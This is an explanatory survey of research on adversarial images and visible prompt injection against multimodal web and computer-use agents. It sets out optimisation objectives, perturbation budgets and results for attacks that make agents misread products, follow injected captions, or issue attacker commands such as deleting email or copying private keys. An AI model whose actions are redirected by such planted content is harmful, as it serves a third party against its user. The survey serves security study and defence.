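# Adversarial images against multimodal web and computer-use agents

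## How agents read images, and how an image can mislead them

A multimodal agent is a program that carries out tasks on websites or desktops for a user, using a model that takes in both images and text. The agent receives a page partly as a picture, chooses the next step, and then clicks, types or calls a tool. An attacker who controls one image on the page, such as a seller with a product photo, can make it adversarial by altering its pixels so slightly that people rarely notice. The altered image then leads the agent to do what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked for.

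### The agent loop

In one task from *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a user asks an agent to buy the least expensive red blanket in an online shop. The agent works in a cycle, which *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides into four stages: observation, model inference, action extraction and execution.

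During observation, the agent's software takes a screenshot and lists the page elements the agent can act on, such as links, buttons and product photos. It can get this list from the page's HTML or from the accessibility tree, a simplified text version of the page that browsers produce for assistive technology. It can also draw a numbered box around each element on the screenshot, a technique called Set-of-Marks. Each element gets an identifier. For example, a line of text might record that element 33 is a button labelled "Add to Cart".

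A listing for a red blanket may show the colour only in the photo. Some agents therefore add a captioner, a second and usually smaller model that turns each image into a short description. The software places the description in the page text beside the image's number.

The policy model, which chooses the next action, receives all of this along with the user's request, the page address and the previous action. It writes a few sentences of reasoning and ends with a command such as "click [21]". The software extracts the command, discards the rest of the text, clicks the element numbered 21 in the browser, and starts again on the page that opens. The numbers are reassigned each time the page is rendered. If the shop reorders its listings, 21 may be a different blanket, so an attacker who trains an image to make the model output one fixed number can end up promoting a competitor.

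The computer-use tools that the large AI companies sell to developers rely more heavily on the picture. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Computer use tool*, the model receives a screenshot and answers with an action and a pair of pixel coordinates. The developer's application then performs the click and sends back the results, including new screenshots. Google's *Computer use* describes the same cycle, with coordinates on a 1000 by 1000 grid that the application scales to the real screen, and OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a built-in loop of the same form. This design needs no captioner or numbered list, so a product photo reaches the policy model only as part of the screenshot. Anthropic warns developers that "instructions on webpages or contained in images might override your instructions".

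### VisualWebArena

Much of the research on attacks against web agents uses VisualWebArena or something built on it. Koh and colleagues wrote 910 tasks for three websites that researchers can host on their own machines: a classifieds site with 65,955 listings, a forum modelled on Reddit with 31,464 posts, and a shop with product data from Amazon. Every task requires the agent to interpret an image, and in about a quarter of them the request itself includes one.

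A small program scores each attempt 1 or 0 by checking the agent's answer or the final state of the website. For the blanket task, it checks that the latest order contains the right product. This scoring suits attack research well because the same kind of program can check whether an attacker's goal was achieved. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) extended the environment in this way.

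The best 2024 agent in the main experiments solved only 16.4% of the ordinary tasks, while college students solved 88.7% of a sample of 230. Those figures are now out of date, but they come from a period when designers added captioners because captions improved results. GPT-4 solved 7.25% of tasks from page text alone and 12.75% when the text included captions.

Agents that benefit from captions also depend on them. In one task, the user supplied a photo of Pittsburgh and asked for that city's forum. The captioner produced "city skyline with many tall buildings", so the agent that relied on the caption could not tell which city it was and failed the task. If an attacker could cause a false caption, it might lead the agent to do something other than what the user asked.

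### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to alter a model's output. Models usually tolerate random noise of the same size. The perturbation budget is the most that any pixel value may change, a limit known as an L-infinity bound. Because the limit applies to each value separately, an attacker may change every pixel in the image by up to that amount.

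*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives the standard formulation. In a targeted attack, the attacker adds a change δ to the original image x to push the model F towards a chosen output y*. The attacker looks for the δ that minimizes the loss L(F(x + δ), y*), which measures how far the model's output is from y*, while keeping every entry of δ between −ε and ε, where ε is the budget. An untargeted attack only pushes the output away from the correct one, which is less useful to someone who wants a particular product in the cart.

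Attackers usually find δ with projected gradient descent. The attacker runs the image through the model, measures the loss, and computes its gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would bring the output closer to the target. The attacker then moves the values a small step in the helpful direction, clips any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value, and repeats the procedure many times. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

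Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a budget of 16, for example, a value of 120 may end up between 104 and 136, and a value of 250 between 234 and 255, the maximum. A colour photo of 300 by 300 pixels has three values per pixel, so the attacker has 270,000 numbers to adjust. That photo would fill about 3.4% of a 1280 by 2048 pixel screenshot, the size Koh and colleagues used for their main agents. Each adjustment matters little by itself, but the attack works because a very large number of them push the output the same way.

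Adversarial text is harder to search for than an adversarial image, because words can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixel values can. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compared images and text as inputs to MiniGPT-4, an open model in which a 224 by 224 image takes up as much of the input as 32 text tokens. The image can take roughly 10^362,507 different values and the text at most 10^128. The search for adversarial text also needed about twelve times as much computation as the search for an adversarial image.

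Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters. Attackers who have them are said to have white-box access, and all others have black-box access. Black-box attackers can query the model repeatedly and learn from its answers, or they can compute the image on an open model and rely on transfer, which means that the image also works on the target model. Whether these attacks threaten commercial agents, whose parameters are secret, depends largely on how often transfer succeeds.

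### From chat models to agents

Researchers have studied adversarial images since 2013, at first as a problem for image classifiers. In 2023 several groups used them against chat models that accept pictures. Qi and colleagues optimised a single image, within a perturbation budget of 16, to make a model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. Given that image, the model also complied with harmful requests unrelated to those sentences.

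In *Image Hijacks* (2024, first released in 2023), Bailey, Ong and colleagues sought finer control. They trained images against LLaVA, an open chat model, to produce a chosen behaviour whatever the user typed. These behaviours included replying with a fixed sentence that pointed the user to a malicious website, outputting a command that would email the user's text to the attacker, and answering as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. The table gives success rates for perturbations spread over the whole image.

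| Behaviour | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence, exact match required | 0% | 94% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Valid email command containing the user's text | 0% | 80% | 73% | 90% | 96% |
| Answers consistent with the tower being in Rome | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 40% |

For the first two behaviours, the attack's success jumps abruptly between budgets of 2 and 4, and larger budgets add little. Planting a false belief was much harder. Short, rigid outputs, such as agent commands, are evidently easier to force than a consistent change in what the model treats as true.

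Images trained on LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, another open model, and images trained on BLIP-2 never worked on LLaVA. An image trained on LLaVA and a second model together succeeded 99.8% and 80.6% of the time on those models, respectively, but 0% of the time on BLIP-2. Qi and colleagues, however, found that their images did transfer among three open models. The two results are compatible because weakening a model's refusals is a much less specific goal than making it produce an exact sentence. Bailey and colleagues add that the attacks known to transfer at the time changed how a model interpreted an image but did not dictate its reply. An attacker targeting a shopping agent may only need to give it a false impression of a product.

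In a chat-window jailbreak, the user is the attacker and uploads the image on purpose. In the scenarios Bailey and colleagues considered, the attacker has to get the image in front of someone else's assistant, for example through a website. A web agent fetches the image on its own as it works, and its user may never look at the page. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the attacker is an ordinary seller or forum member who can alter only their own photo and has no access to the user's request or the rest of the site.

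In this case, that attacker also controls less than 5% of the pixels the model receives. The hijack experiments suggest how much this could matter. A square patch in a fixed position, covering 7% of the image, made the model output the fixed sentence 95% of the time but the email command only 4% of the time. When the patch could land anywhere, it had to cover 51% of the image to reach 98% on the fixed sentence. The patches could be any colour, so they were plainly visible. Bailey and colleagues limited either how much the pixels could change or how much of the image could change, never both, but a seller who wants to stay unnoticed faces both limits. The seller's photo also has to compete with other products that fit the request equally well.

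An agent's software turns the model's output into actions. Bailey and colleagues pointed out that if an assistant acts by writing commands, whoever controls its text controls what it does. Fu and colleagues studied this misuse of tools in the same year. But a sentence that would fool a person in a chat window has no effect on a browser if the software finds no valid command in it. *AgentHijack* (2026), a study of desktop agents, therefore follows each attack from the model's text through the parsed action to the resulting state of the computer. It counts an end-to-end success only if that state has changed as intended, for example if a configuration file was modified or a service stopped. Studies that check only the model's text use an easier test, so their success rates are not comparable with rates for completed actions.

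### Visible deception

An attacker can mislead an agent with plainly visible content on a page, such as pop-ups, fake buttons and written commands. These attacks require neither gradients nor access to a model. They are a form of indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in content that an agent reads.

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) showed pop-ups to agents built on five models from 2024. They ran the tests in VisualWebArena and in OSWorld, a similar environment for desktop tasks. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. This is a rate per step, not the share of tasks that went wrong, and it applies to an attacker who knows the user's request and can echo it in the pop-up. When the attacker had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the rate fell to 54%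 or less in OSWorld and to 8% in VisualWebArena. Zhang and colleagues argue that it matters little whether a human could spot such an attack if the agent works with little or no supervision.

That argument holds for a fully unattended agent. It is weaker when a shop's moderators inspect listings or the user glances at the page before paying, because a photo that looks normal then has a clear advantage. Such a photo also lets the seller deny having done anything.

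*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents go beyond a first click and complete a malicious task. Its 306 cases place written instructions on imitations of five kinds of site, from Amazon to email, and three language models vote on whether the agent completed the task. Agents controlling a whole computer did so in up to 51% of cases on a given site, and browser agents in up to 100%. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task 97% of the time when the user had asked for replies to emails, but only 17% of the time when the user had asked for a summary.

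These numbers are already out of date. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) points out that published success rates of 42% to 98% cluster on retired models and on the weakest model in each study. Hand-written attacks of the same types had no success in 140 multi-step attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios for a newer Anthropic model, citing the company's system card. Both results concern instructions written into the page. A perturbed product photo can mislead an agent without containing any text that a filter could catch or a model could recognize as a command, so resistance to written instructions is weak evidence of resistance to altered pixels.

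## Images that make a model issue an attacker's command

A chat assistant with access to email sends a message by writing a line of text in a fixed format, called a tool call. The software around the model scans every reply for tool calls, runs the ones it recognizes and hides them from the user. Even if an attacker caused the call, the user sees what looks like an ordinary answer.

### A normal answer with a tool call attached

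Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, trained images to make a model answer the user's question normally but also issue the attacker's tool call. In their scenario, the user may ask about the image or anything else. The image reaches the model because the user found it on social media and tried it out, or because the model read a web page that contained it.

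If the model gets the tool's name wrong or leaves out part of the call, nothing runs and the user can see the broken command in the chat. If the format is right but the contents are wrong, the tool runs but may not help the attacker. For example, it might send an email to an address that doesn't exist.

Suppose the user asks a question q, the model's normal reply is r, and the attacker wants the tool call t. The attacker looks for the change δ to the image x that minimizes

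−log P(t | r, q, x + δ) − λ₁ log P(r | q, x + δ) + λ₂ ‖δ‖

The first term is small when the model is likely to write the tool call after its normal reply. The second is small when the model is likely to give that normal reply. The third measures the size of the change to the image, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms relative to the first. The third term discourages large changes but, unlike a perturbation budget, does not limit the change to any one pixel. Fu and colleagues therefore report each finished image's structural similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. They treat images that score 0.9 or more as typically indistinguishable from the original to people.

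The tool call and the reply have separate terms because the call must be exact, while users accept many different answers to the same question. When Fu and colleagues removed the reply term, the image for deleting email still worked, and its success rate on questions unrelated to the picture rose from 78% to 89%. But the answers to those questions began to include details from the picture, which a user might find odd.

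An image trained with a single question may work only with that question. Fu and colleagues instead averaged the objective over many questions, each paired with the model's own normal reply. Some were general questions about images, but most were everyday instructions unrelated to any picture. A pixel change that helps with one wording but hurts with others does little to improve the average, so the training favours changes that push the model towards the tool call whatever the user types. The image can therefore work on questions it was never trained with.

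### How often the tool call came out right

The experiments used one open model, LLaMA Adapter, and three base pictures: a logo, a computer-generated image and a stock photo. The five target commands included deleting all the user's email and copying the conversation into a web link. When the chat window loaded the link, the attacker would receive the conversation.

Two training runs that differed only in their random starting point could produce a nearly perfect image and a useless one. Fu and colleagues report the best of three runs in each case because they reason that an attacker would also keep the best image. The figures are therefore closer to what an attacker can achieve with several attempts than to what an average run produces. Training one image took eight to ten hours on a single graphics card.

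The table gives the range across the three pictures, on questions that were not used in training.

| Effect of the command | Image questions: correct format | Image questions: exact command | Unrelated questions: correct format | Unrelated questions: exact command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all email | 90–98% | 90–98% | 55–78% | 55–78% |
| Send the attacker a greeting | 92–100% | 92–100% | 61–69% | 58–69% |
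| Email a link to a third party | 86–100% | 0–100% | 31–61% | 0–56% |
| Book a flight | 0–46% | 0–44% | 0–9% | 0–9% |
| Copy the conversation into a link | 0–34% | 0–10% | 0–27% | 0–8% |

The abstract reports a success rate of about 98%, which fits the results for the email commands when the user asks about the image. When the user asks about something else, no command succeeded more than 78% of the time. The two hardest commands mostly failed in both cases. With one of the three pictures, the command to email a link had the correct format 86% of the time but never the correct contents, so in most of those conversations the software would have sent an email other than the one the attacker wanted.

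Copying the conversation is hard because the right output depends on what the user typed, which the model has to repeat and encode for a web address. The other four commands are fixed strings.

Fu and colleagues also tested the email images on questions about each picture and on new general questions. Most remained effective, but the success rate of the weakest image for deleting email fell from 90% to 62% on the picture questions.

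The attack could issue harder commands reliably only when the image no longer had to look normal. Without the penalty on image changes, the flight-booking command succeeded 98% of the time on questions about the image and about half the time on unrelated ones, but similarity to the original image fell to 0.51, a plainly visible distortion. Copying the conversation exactly never succeeded more than 36% of the time, even without the penalty.

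### Would the user notice?

Fu and colleagues' measurements support a weaker claim than their statement that the attacks "do not noticeably affect the conversation". Three computer science students judged by majority vote whether replies to 214 questions were natural and reasonable. With the attack, approval fell from 48% to 37% for questions about the image and from 86% to 77% for unrelated questions.

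LLaMA Adapter often described pictures badly even without an attack, with only 48% approval on image questions. One more poor answer would therefore hardly have made a user suspicious, though the same loss of quality might be more noticeable in a better model. But reply quality fell less when the attack worked. Among replies with a correctly formatted tool call, approval fell only from 48% to 45% for image questions and from 90% to 83% for unrelated ones.

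GPT-4 was much better at spotting the difference. Fu and colleagues gave it one attacked reply and three clean replies to the same question and asked which was the most different. It picked the attacked reply 83% of the time for questions about the image and 69% for unrelated questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Its choices barely predicted which replies the students disliked, so a reply can evidently differ from the usual ones and still seem reasonable to a person. A user sees only one reply and has no clean version to compare it with, so a casual user could miss the attack.

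These results come from one model, and the attacker had access to its parameters. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the images work on other models. The image was also the model's entire visual input and was already at the resolution the model expects. A follow-up paper, *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024), focuses mainly on computed text prompts. Prompts computed on open models also worked on the commercial chatbots LeChat and ChatGLM, but the paper tests images only on a small open model.

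### What changes in a screenshot

For a computer-use agent, the attacker's image is only one part of a screenshot, which the software processes before the model sees it. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) worked out how to train an image under these conditions and called the result a malicious image patch. They attacked agents built on Llama 3.2 Vision, a family of open models, in a Windows desktop test environment.

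In one setting, the patch sat in the middle of the desktop wallpaper and covered about 14% of the screen. In the other, it was the picture in a social media post and covered about 12%. Both are several times the share of a typical product photo. Pixel values could change by up to 25 steps, with smaller changes towards the edges of the wallpaper patch to make it harder to see.

Many agents get their numbered boxes and element list from a screen parser, a program that works from the screenshot alone. The parser provides no gradient, so an attacker cannot train a patch through it. Aichberger and colleagues instead ran the parser first, then trained the patch on the screenshot with the boxes already drawn, in a region that contained none. The altered pixels could have caused the parser to draw new boxes over the patch, so they checked for this at intervals and found that it never happened.

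The software then shrinks the screenshot to fit the model, which blends neighbouring pixels and can wash out a finely tuned pattern. Aichberger and colleagues therefore built an approximation of the resizing into the training, so that the gradient accounted for the image the model would receive. They also rounded the pixel values to whole numbers after every step, because an ordinary screenshot would not preserve a pattern that depends on fractions.

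The context around the patch is the hardest part to control. The attacker doesn't know what the user has asked for, which icons or posts will be on the screen, or what the agent has done so far. In these tests the model read roughly 4,000 to 6,000 tokens of text along with each screenshot.

One target command overloaded the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website. A test counted as a success if the model's output matched the attacker's text exactly. The table shows the success rates when the model always chose its most likely next word and when it sampled more freely. The ranges cover both commands and, except in the last row, both settings.

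| Training and test | Most likely words | Free sampling |
|---|---|---|
| One request and one screen; same pair in the test | 100% | 100% |
| One request and one screen; new requests, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One request and one screen; same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Twelve requests and twelve screens; new requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| As above, with a different screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
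| Social media patch met after earlier steps, on new screens | 42–67% | 38–45% |

A patch trained on one screen did not work on any other. Training on a dozen requests and a dozen screens solved this, much as training on many questions had for Fu and colleagues. But the new screens were similar to the training screens. Icons were in different places, or different posts appeared further down the feed, but the patch stayed where it had been in training, nothing covered it, and the attacker's post always came first.

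For the last row, the agent started at an empty desktop and took between one and ten steps to reach the social media site. By then its input included a record of its earlier actions. This setup is closer to normal use, and the attack worked less often.

Aichberger and colleagues also trained one patch on three Llama models at once, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time on each. It never succeeded on a fourth Llama model, even though that model was the base version of one of the three, before the developer trained it to follow instructions.

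Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a low success rate would be dangerous. If hundreds of millions of people used such agents, one success in a million would compromise hundreds of computers, and a hijacked agent might repost the patch for other agents to find. They did not test whether the patch spreads this way. Their estimate also holds only if a large share of those people use a model the patch was trained on, which is plausible for popular open models. The experiments give no reason to expect similar success against agents whose parameters are secret.

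### From the model's text to a real effect

*AgentHijack*, released in September 2026, measured how many attacks succeed in the model's text but have no real effect on the computer. Its 15 malicious goals included copying a private key, changing a configuration file and deleting a folder. It tested each goal on two web pages with each of four harmless user tasks, for 120 cases per model and 600 across five open models. The attacker trained the patch on the same model it was used against.

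The model produced the attacker's full text in 507 cases (84.5%). The agent's software recognized the intended action in 282 cases (47.0%), and the computer reached the attacker's intended state in 122 (20.3%).

| Model | Attacker's text produced | Action recognized | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
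| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

UI-TARS is the most vulnerable of the five models when judged by its text, but the safest when judged by what happened to the computer, because none of its 120 cases ended in the effect the attacker intended. In live runs it tended to click in the wrong place or repeat an action. EvoCUA often kept inspecting the page instead of acting. These agents were protected largely by their clumsiness, which is poor security because a more capable agent might carry out the same command.

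The results are also uneven across models. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 real effects, and the rate across the other four models is 11.5%, compared with 20.3% for all five.

Some of the loss between text and action may come from testing on live pages rather than from the software that reads the model's output. *AgentHijack* describes the text measure as offline in its account of the method but reports it with the results of the live runs. If the texts came from saved screenshots, only the actions were tested on live pages, where the browser's rendering, cropping and compression disturb the pattern.

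The tasks also made the attack easier. All four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, the window in which a user types commands, so the patch only had to add a command there. An agent browsing an online shop would first have to leave the browser, and some agents have no terminal. A successful attack could be hard to notice. In one run the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file for the attacker and then went back to the software installation the user had asked for.

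The success rates from Fu and colleagues and from Aichberger and colleagues also measure only the text the model writes, not whether the agent carries out the command. The success rate might drop less at that second step for malicious image patches than for *AgentHijack*, because the patches make the model write a complete program that the agent's software can run at once.

In a separate test, *AgentHijack* found that a patch worked only at the position used in training. The model produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 attempts with the patch there, and in 0 of 96 with it at eight surrounding positions. Someone who owns the whole page can fix an image's position, at least for a known screen size, but a seller usually can't because the shop decides where each photo appears. Han and colleagues instead trained images to make the agent choose the attacker's item on pages where the position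 and the neighbouring items vary.

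## Product images that redirect web agents: the VisualWebArena-Adv study

Wu and colleagues altered an item's photo so that the agent, or the captioning model it uses, would misdescribe the item. The agent then generates the command itself, using whatever number the item has on that page. This avoids the problem of position, because the image isn't trained to produce a command. To measure how often the attack works, they built VisualWebArena-Adv, a set of 200 attack tasks.

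### The attacker and the tasks

The attacker is an ordinary seller or forum member who controls one picture, called the trigger image, and may change each of its pixel values by at most 16/256 of the full range. In separate tests, the attacker leaves the picture unchanged and adds text to their own listing.

Each task combines an ordinary VisualWebArena task with a goal for the attacker. In what Wu and colleagues call "illusioning", the attacker tries to make the agent believe something false, such as the wrong colour for an object, the wrong price, the wrong mileage for a used car or the wrong email address for the seller. In "goal misdirection", the attacker tries to change what the agent does, such as making it put the attacker's item in the cart or leave a positive comment when the user asked for a negative one.

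An attack succeeds only if the agent reaches the attacker's specific goal. Failing the user's task in some other way does not count as a success.

Wu and colleagues first ran the best existing VisualWebArena agent on each candidate task and kept only the tasks it solved. They then picked the trigger at random from the content the agent had seen while solving the task, and started the attacked run on the page where the trigger appeared. Without these steps, an attack might fail only because the agent was too weak for the task or never saw the photo.

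The attack success rates apply to agents that have already reached the attacker's page. A seller whose listing sits far down the search results would succeed less often. The tasks are also much easier than the benchmark they come from. Without an attack, the strongest agent solved 82% of them.

### Two ways to alter the photo

The first method attacks the captioner. The policy model may be a commercial one with secret parameters, but the captioner is often a small open model that anyone can download. In this study it was LLaVA. The attacker chooses a text z and looks for the change δ to the photo x that maximizes

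log P(z | x + δ),

the log-probability that the captioner writes z when it sees the altered photo. The attacker has white-box access to the captioner, so the attack doesn't depend on transfer as long as the agent uses that captioner.

Wu and colleagues made LLaVA write ordinary captions with the wrong colour, captions that contradicted the price in the listing, and long instructions addressed to the agent. The agent's software then pasted this output into the page text as if it described the photo. The attack is therefore a text prompt injection, although the injected text never appears on the website.

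The second method is for agents without an open captioner. It uses CLIP, a family of open models that place images and text in one space, so that a photo lies close to sentences that describe it. Suppose a user wants a white phone and the attacker is selling a black one. The attacker picks a target description y⁺, a white phone, and a negative description y⁻, a black phone. In simplified form, the attacker then looks for the δ that maximizes

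Σᵢ [ sᵢ(x + δ, y⁺) − sᵢ(x + δ, y⁻) ],

where sᵢ is the similarity between image and text according to the i-th of four CLIP models. The first term pulls the photo towards the false description and the second pushes it away from the true one.

The attacker computes this image using CLIP, without querying the commercial model, and relies on the image misleading that model too. Wu and colleagues tested this by asking OpenAI's GPT-4V to describe altered photos. When the attacker wanted it to misreport something visible, such as an object or a colour, 71% of its descriptions matched the attacker's target. This fell to 46% without the negative description, and to between 9% and 31% when the attacker used only one of the four CLIP models. A pattern that works on all four is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them.

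Transfer is easier here than it was for Bailey and colleagues because many descriptions of a white phone would serve the seller equally well.

### How often the attacks worked

The main results are for an agent built on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model.

| Attack on the GPT-4o agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Text added to the listing | 40% |
| Altered photo, agent uses the open captioner | 31% |
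| Altered photo (CLIP), GPT-4o captions each image itself | 19% |
| Altered photo (CLIP), GPT-4o sees only the screenshot | 10% |

Plain text worked better than every image attack, even though Wu and colleagues had chosen its wording to work on GPT-4V. They still consider the image attacks the more realistic threat.

The most successful image attack requires an agent that uses an open captioner. The commercial computer-use tools don't have one, so the last row is the closest match for them. That row corresponds to about 20 of the 200 tasks.

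The figure most often associated with the study is the success rate of "up to 67%" that Wu and colleagues report in the abstract. They measured it on GPT-4V with an attacked open captioner. The same attack on GPT-4o succeeded 31% of the time, as shown in the table.

An earlier version of the paper breaks the results down by model and by type of goal. It reports CLIP attack results only for false beliefs, because that attack can't insert instructions. Its CLIP figures for GPT-4o are nearly twice those in the final version, probably because the final figures appear to average over both types of goal.

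| | GPT-4V | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's task solved, no attack, open captioner | 82% | 62% | 61% | 74% |
| User's task solved, no attack, screenshot only | 60% | 44% | 46% | 73% |
| Captioner attack, false belief | 75% | 56% | 58% | 48% |
| Captioner attack, changed action | 57% | 28% | 45% | 11% |
| CLIP attack, false belief, model's own captions | 43% | 32% | 26% | 34% |
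| CLIP attack, false belief, screenshot only | 21% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

GPT-4o resisted attacks meant to change its actions far better than GPT-4V did, but its advantage was smaller against attacks meant to create false beliefs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the instruction hierarchy, training that teaches a model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. Such training helps less when the caption contains no instruction and only misstates the colour of a phone.

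The first two rows of the table also weaken the case for captioners. GPT-4V solved 22 percentage points more of the users' tasks with captions than without, so a developer had a good reason to accept the risk. GPT-4o solved only one point more, and the captioner made the agent much easier to attack.

When GPT-4V was asked to describe the photos altered by the captioner attack, its descriptions were accurate 95% of the time and never contained the attacker's text. In the agent, however, it received the false caption along with the photo and usually followed the caption. When the four models wrote their own captions, photos altered to fool LLaVA misled them only 5% or 6% of the time. The attack is therefore unlikely to work if the attacker guesses the wrong captioner.

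A seller also can't know what the next customer will ask for. Wu and colleagues retested photos that had already worked, using the same starting page but a different user request. The captioner attack worked again in 67% to 87% of cases, depending on the model, and the CLIP attack in 56% to 70%. These results support the idea that one altered photo can affect many users, though they provide little evidence about pages where the competing products are different.

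The companies have long since replaced all four models. Han and colleagues later retested the study's attacks on open models, counting only actions that the browser carried out. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) tested a different image attack, with half the pixel budget, on open-weight agents.

### Image size and nearby text

With GPT-4V, the CLIP attack worked about twice as often when the model captioned each photo separately as when it saw only the screenshot. A photo in a screenshot is small, and the surrounding text may reveal what it really shows. Wu and colleagues separated these two effects using an artificial page with four images on a blank background. Only the first image was altered. They asked the model to select the first image that matched the attacker's description.

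| Image and screenshot resolution | No text about the original image | With such text |
|---|---|---|
| 128 in 2048 | 29% | 13% |
| 128 in 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 in 2048 | 40% | 33% |
| 256 in 512 | 55% | 38% |

Accurate text lowered the attack's success rate in all four cases, and roughly halved it for the smaller image. Larger images worked better, and so did smaller screenshots, in which the same image takes up more of the view. The number of pixels the attacker can adjust also seems to matter. With text present, the 256-pixel image in the large screenshot did better than the 128-pixel image in the small one, although it filled a smaller share of the screenshot.

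Wu and colleagues infer that phone apps may be easier to attack than websites, because apps show larger images and less text. On a shopping site, a title such as "black phone" gives the agent some protection. But sellers usually write their own titles, and one who plans to alter the photo could leave out the colour. A false title such as "white phone" would also work, but any customer could report it.

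### Following an attack through the agent

Wu and colleagues developed the Agent Robustness Evaluation framework to find where in an agent an attack becomes stronger or weaker. It represents the agent as a graph. Each node is a component, such as the captioner or the policy model, and each edge carries one component's output to the next. The graph starts at the website.

Every edge gets a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose an edge e carries an output c, for example a caption. The adversarial influence of c, written AdvIn(c), is the highest attack success rate that c could lead to if the attacker did nothing further downstream. The weight of the edge is the average over all the outputs it carries:

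λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)].

In the web tasks, AdvIn(c) is either 0 or 1. A caption scores 1 if a policy model that followed it perfectly would reach the attacker's goal. An action scores 1 if it leads to that goal.

In the paper's example, 80% of the captions contain instructions to pursue the attacker's goal, and the policy model follows half of them. The edge from the captioner to the policy model has a weight of 0.8, because a policy model that followed all of these instructions would have reached the goal 80% of the time. Only 40% of the policy model's actions serve the attacker, so the edge leaving it has a weight of 0.4, which means the policy model halved the attack's influence.

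The drop is steeper for the GPT-4o agent. The captioner attack made 92% of the captions adversarial, but only 31% of the tasks ended in the attacker's goal, so GPT-4o acted on about one adversarial caption in three.

The weight of an edge depends only on what comes before it, so researchers can measure it once and reuse it for agents that differ only in later components. If GPT-4V receives the same captions, the 92% still applies, and the attack's 67% success rate means GPT-4V acted on nearly three in four of the adversarial captions. Developers can use these rates to decide whether to replace the captioner or the policy model.

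The weights measure resistance only to attacks that someone has tried. Wu and colleagues call their attacks a lower bound on the risk, and text written specifically to persuade GPT-4o might have got more than a third of the captions through.

### Adding an evaluator or tree search

Developers often add components that check or compare an agent's actions, such as an evaluator, which judges a finished attempt. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, built evaluators that receive the user's request, the list of actions and usually just the final screenshot. In a design known as Reflexion, when the evaluator rejects an attempt, the agent tries again using a written reflection on what went wrong. This improved a GPT-4 agent's success rate on WebArena, the mostly text-based predecessor of VisualWebArena, by up to 29% in relative terms.

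Tree search compares several possible continuations before committing to one. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), the policy model proposes up to five actions at a time. The agent tries them in the environment, and a value function scores each resulting page between 0 and 1 by how likely it is to fulfil the request. The agent can back out of a poor branch and continue from a better one. On VisualWebArena, tree search raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%.

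Both components give the agent a second assessment, which could stop an attack or help it succeed. Wu and colleagues tested both possibilities using the captioner attack on the GPT-4o agent.

| What the attacker compromises | With evaluator | With tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model's captions only | 25% | 26% |
| Policy model's captions and the added component | 36% | 38% |
| Added component only | 8% | 8% |

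The base agent, with neither component, had a rate of 31%. An evaluator that receives an accurate view of the page can detect a wrong purchase and make the agent try again. A compromised evaluator can reject a correct purchase, and its reflection can push the second attempt towards the attacker's item. A compromised value function can give the attacker's page a high score, but only if the policy model has first proposed an action that leads there, which may help explain why attacking the value function alone rarely worked.

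In the abstract, Wu and colleagues describe the damage from compromised components as relative increases of 15% and 20%. The absolute increases are five percentage points for the evaluator, or about ten of the 200 tasks, and seven points for tree search. A rate of 31% measured on 200 tasks has a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction, although running the agents on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more precise. There is therefore only weak evidence that an agent with a compromised evaluator is worse off than one with no evaluator.

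The gap between a clean and a compromised component is larger, at 11 points (22 tasks) for the evaluator and 12 points (24 tasks) for tree search. It better supports a narrower conclusion, that a checker helps much less, and may do harm, if the attacker can deceive it too.

Wu and colleagues simulated the attacks on the added components by giving them either clean or adversarial captions. They did not train a separate image against each evaluator or value function. The clean condition assumes that the added component receives accurate captions while the policy model receives false ones. If an agent sends the same captions to both, that assumption fails, and an attacker would compromise both with one photo. One of the evaluators that Pan and colleagues tested has its own captioner, which describes the screenshot before a language model judges the attempt. This would help only if the photo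 that fools the agent's captioner does not also fool the evaluator's.

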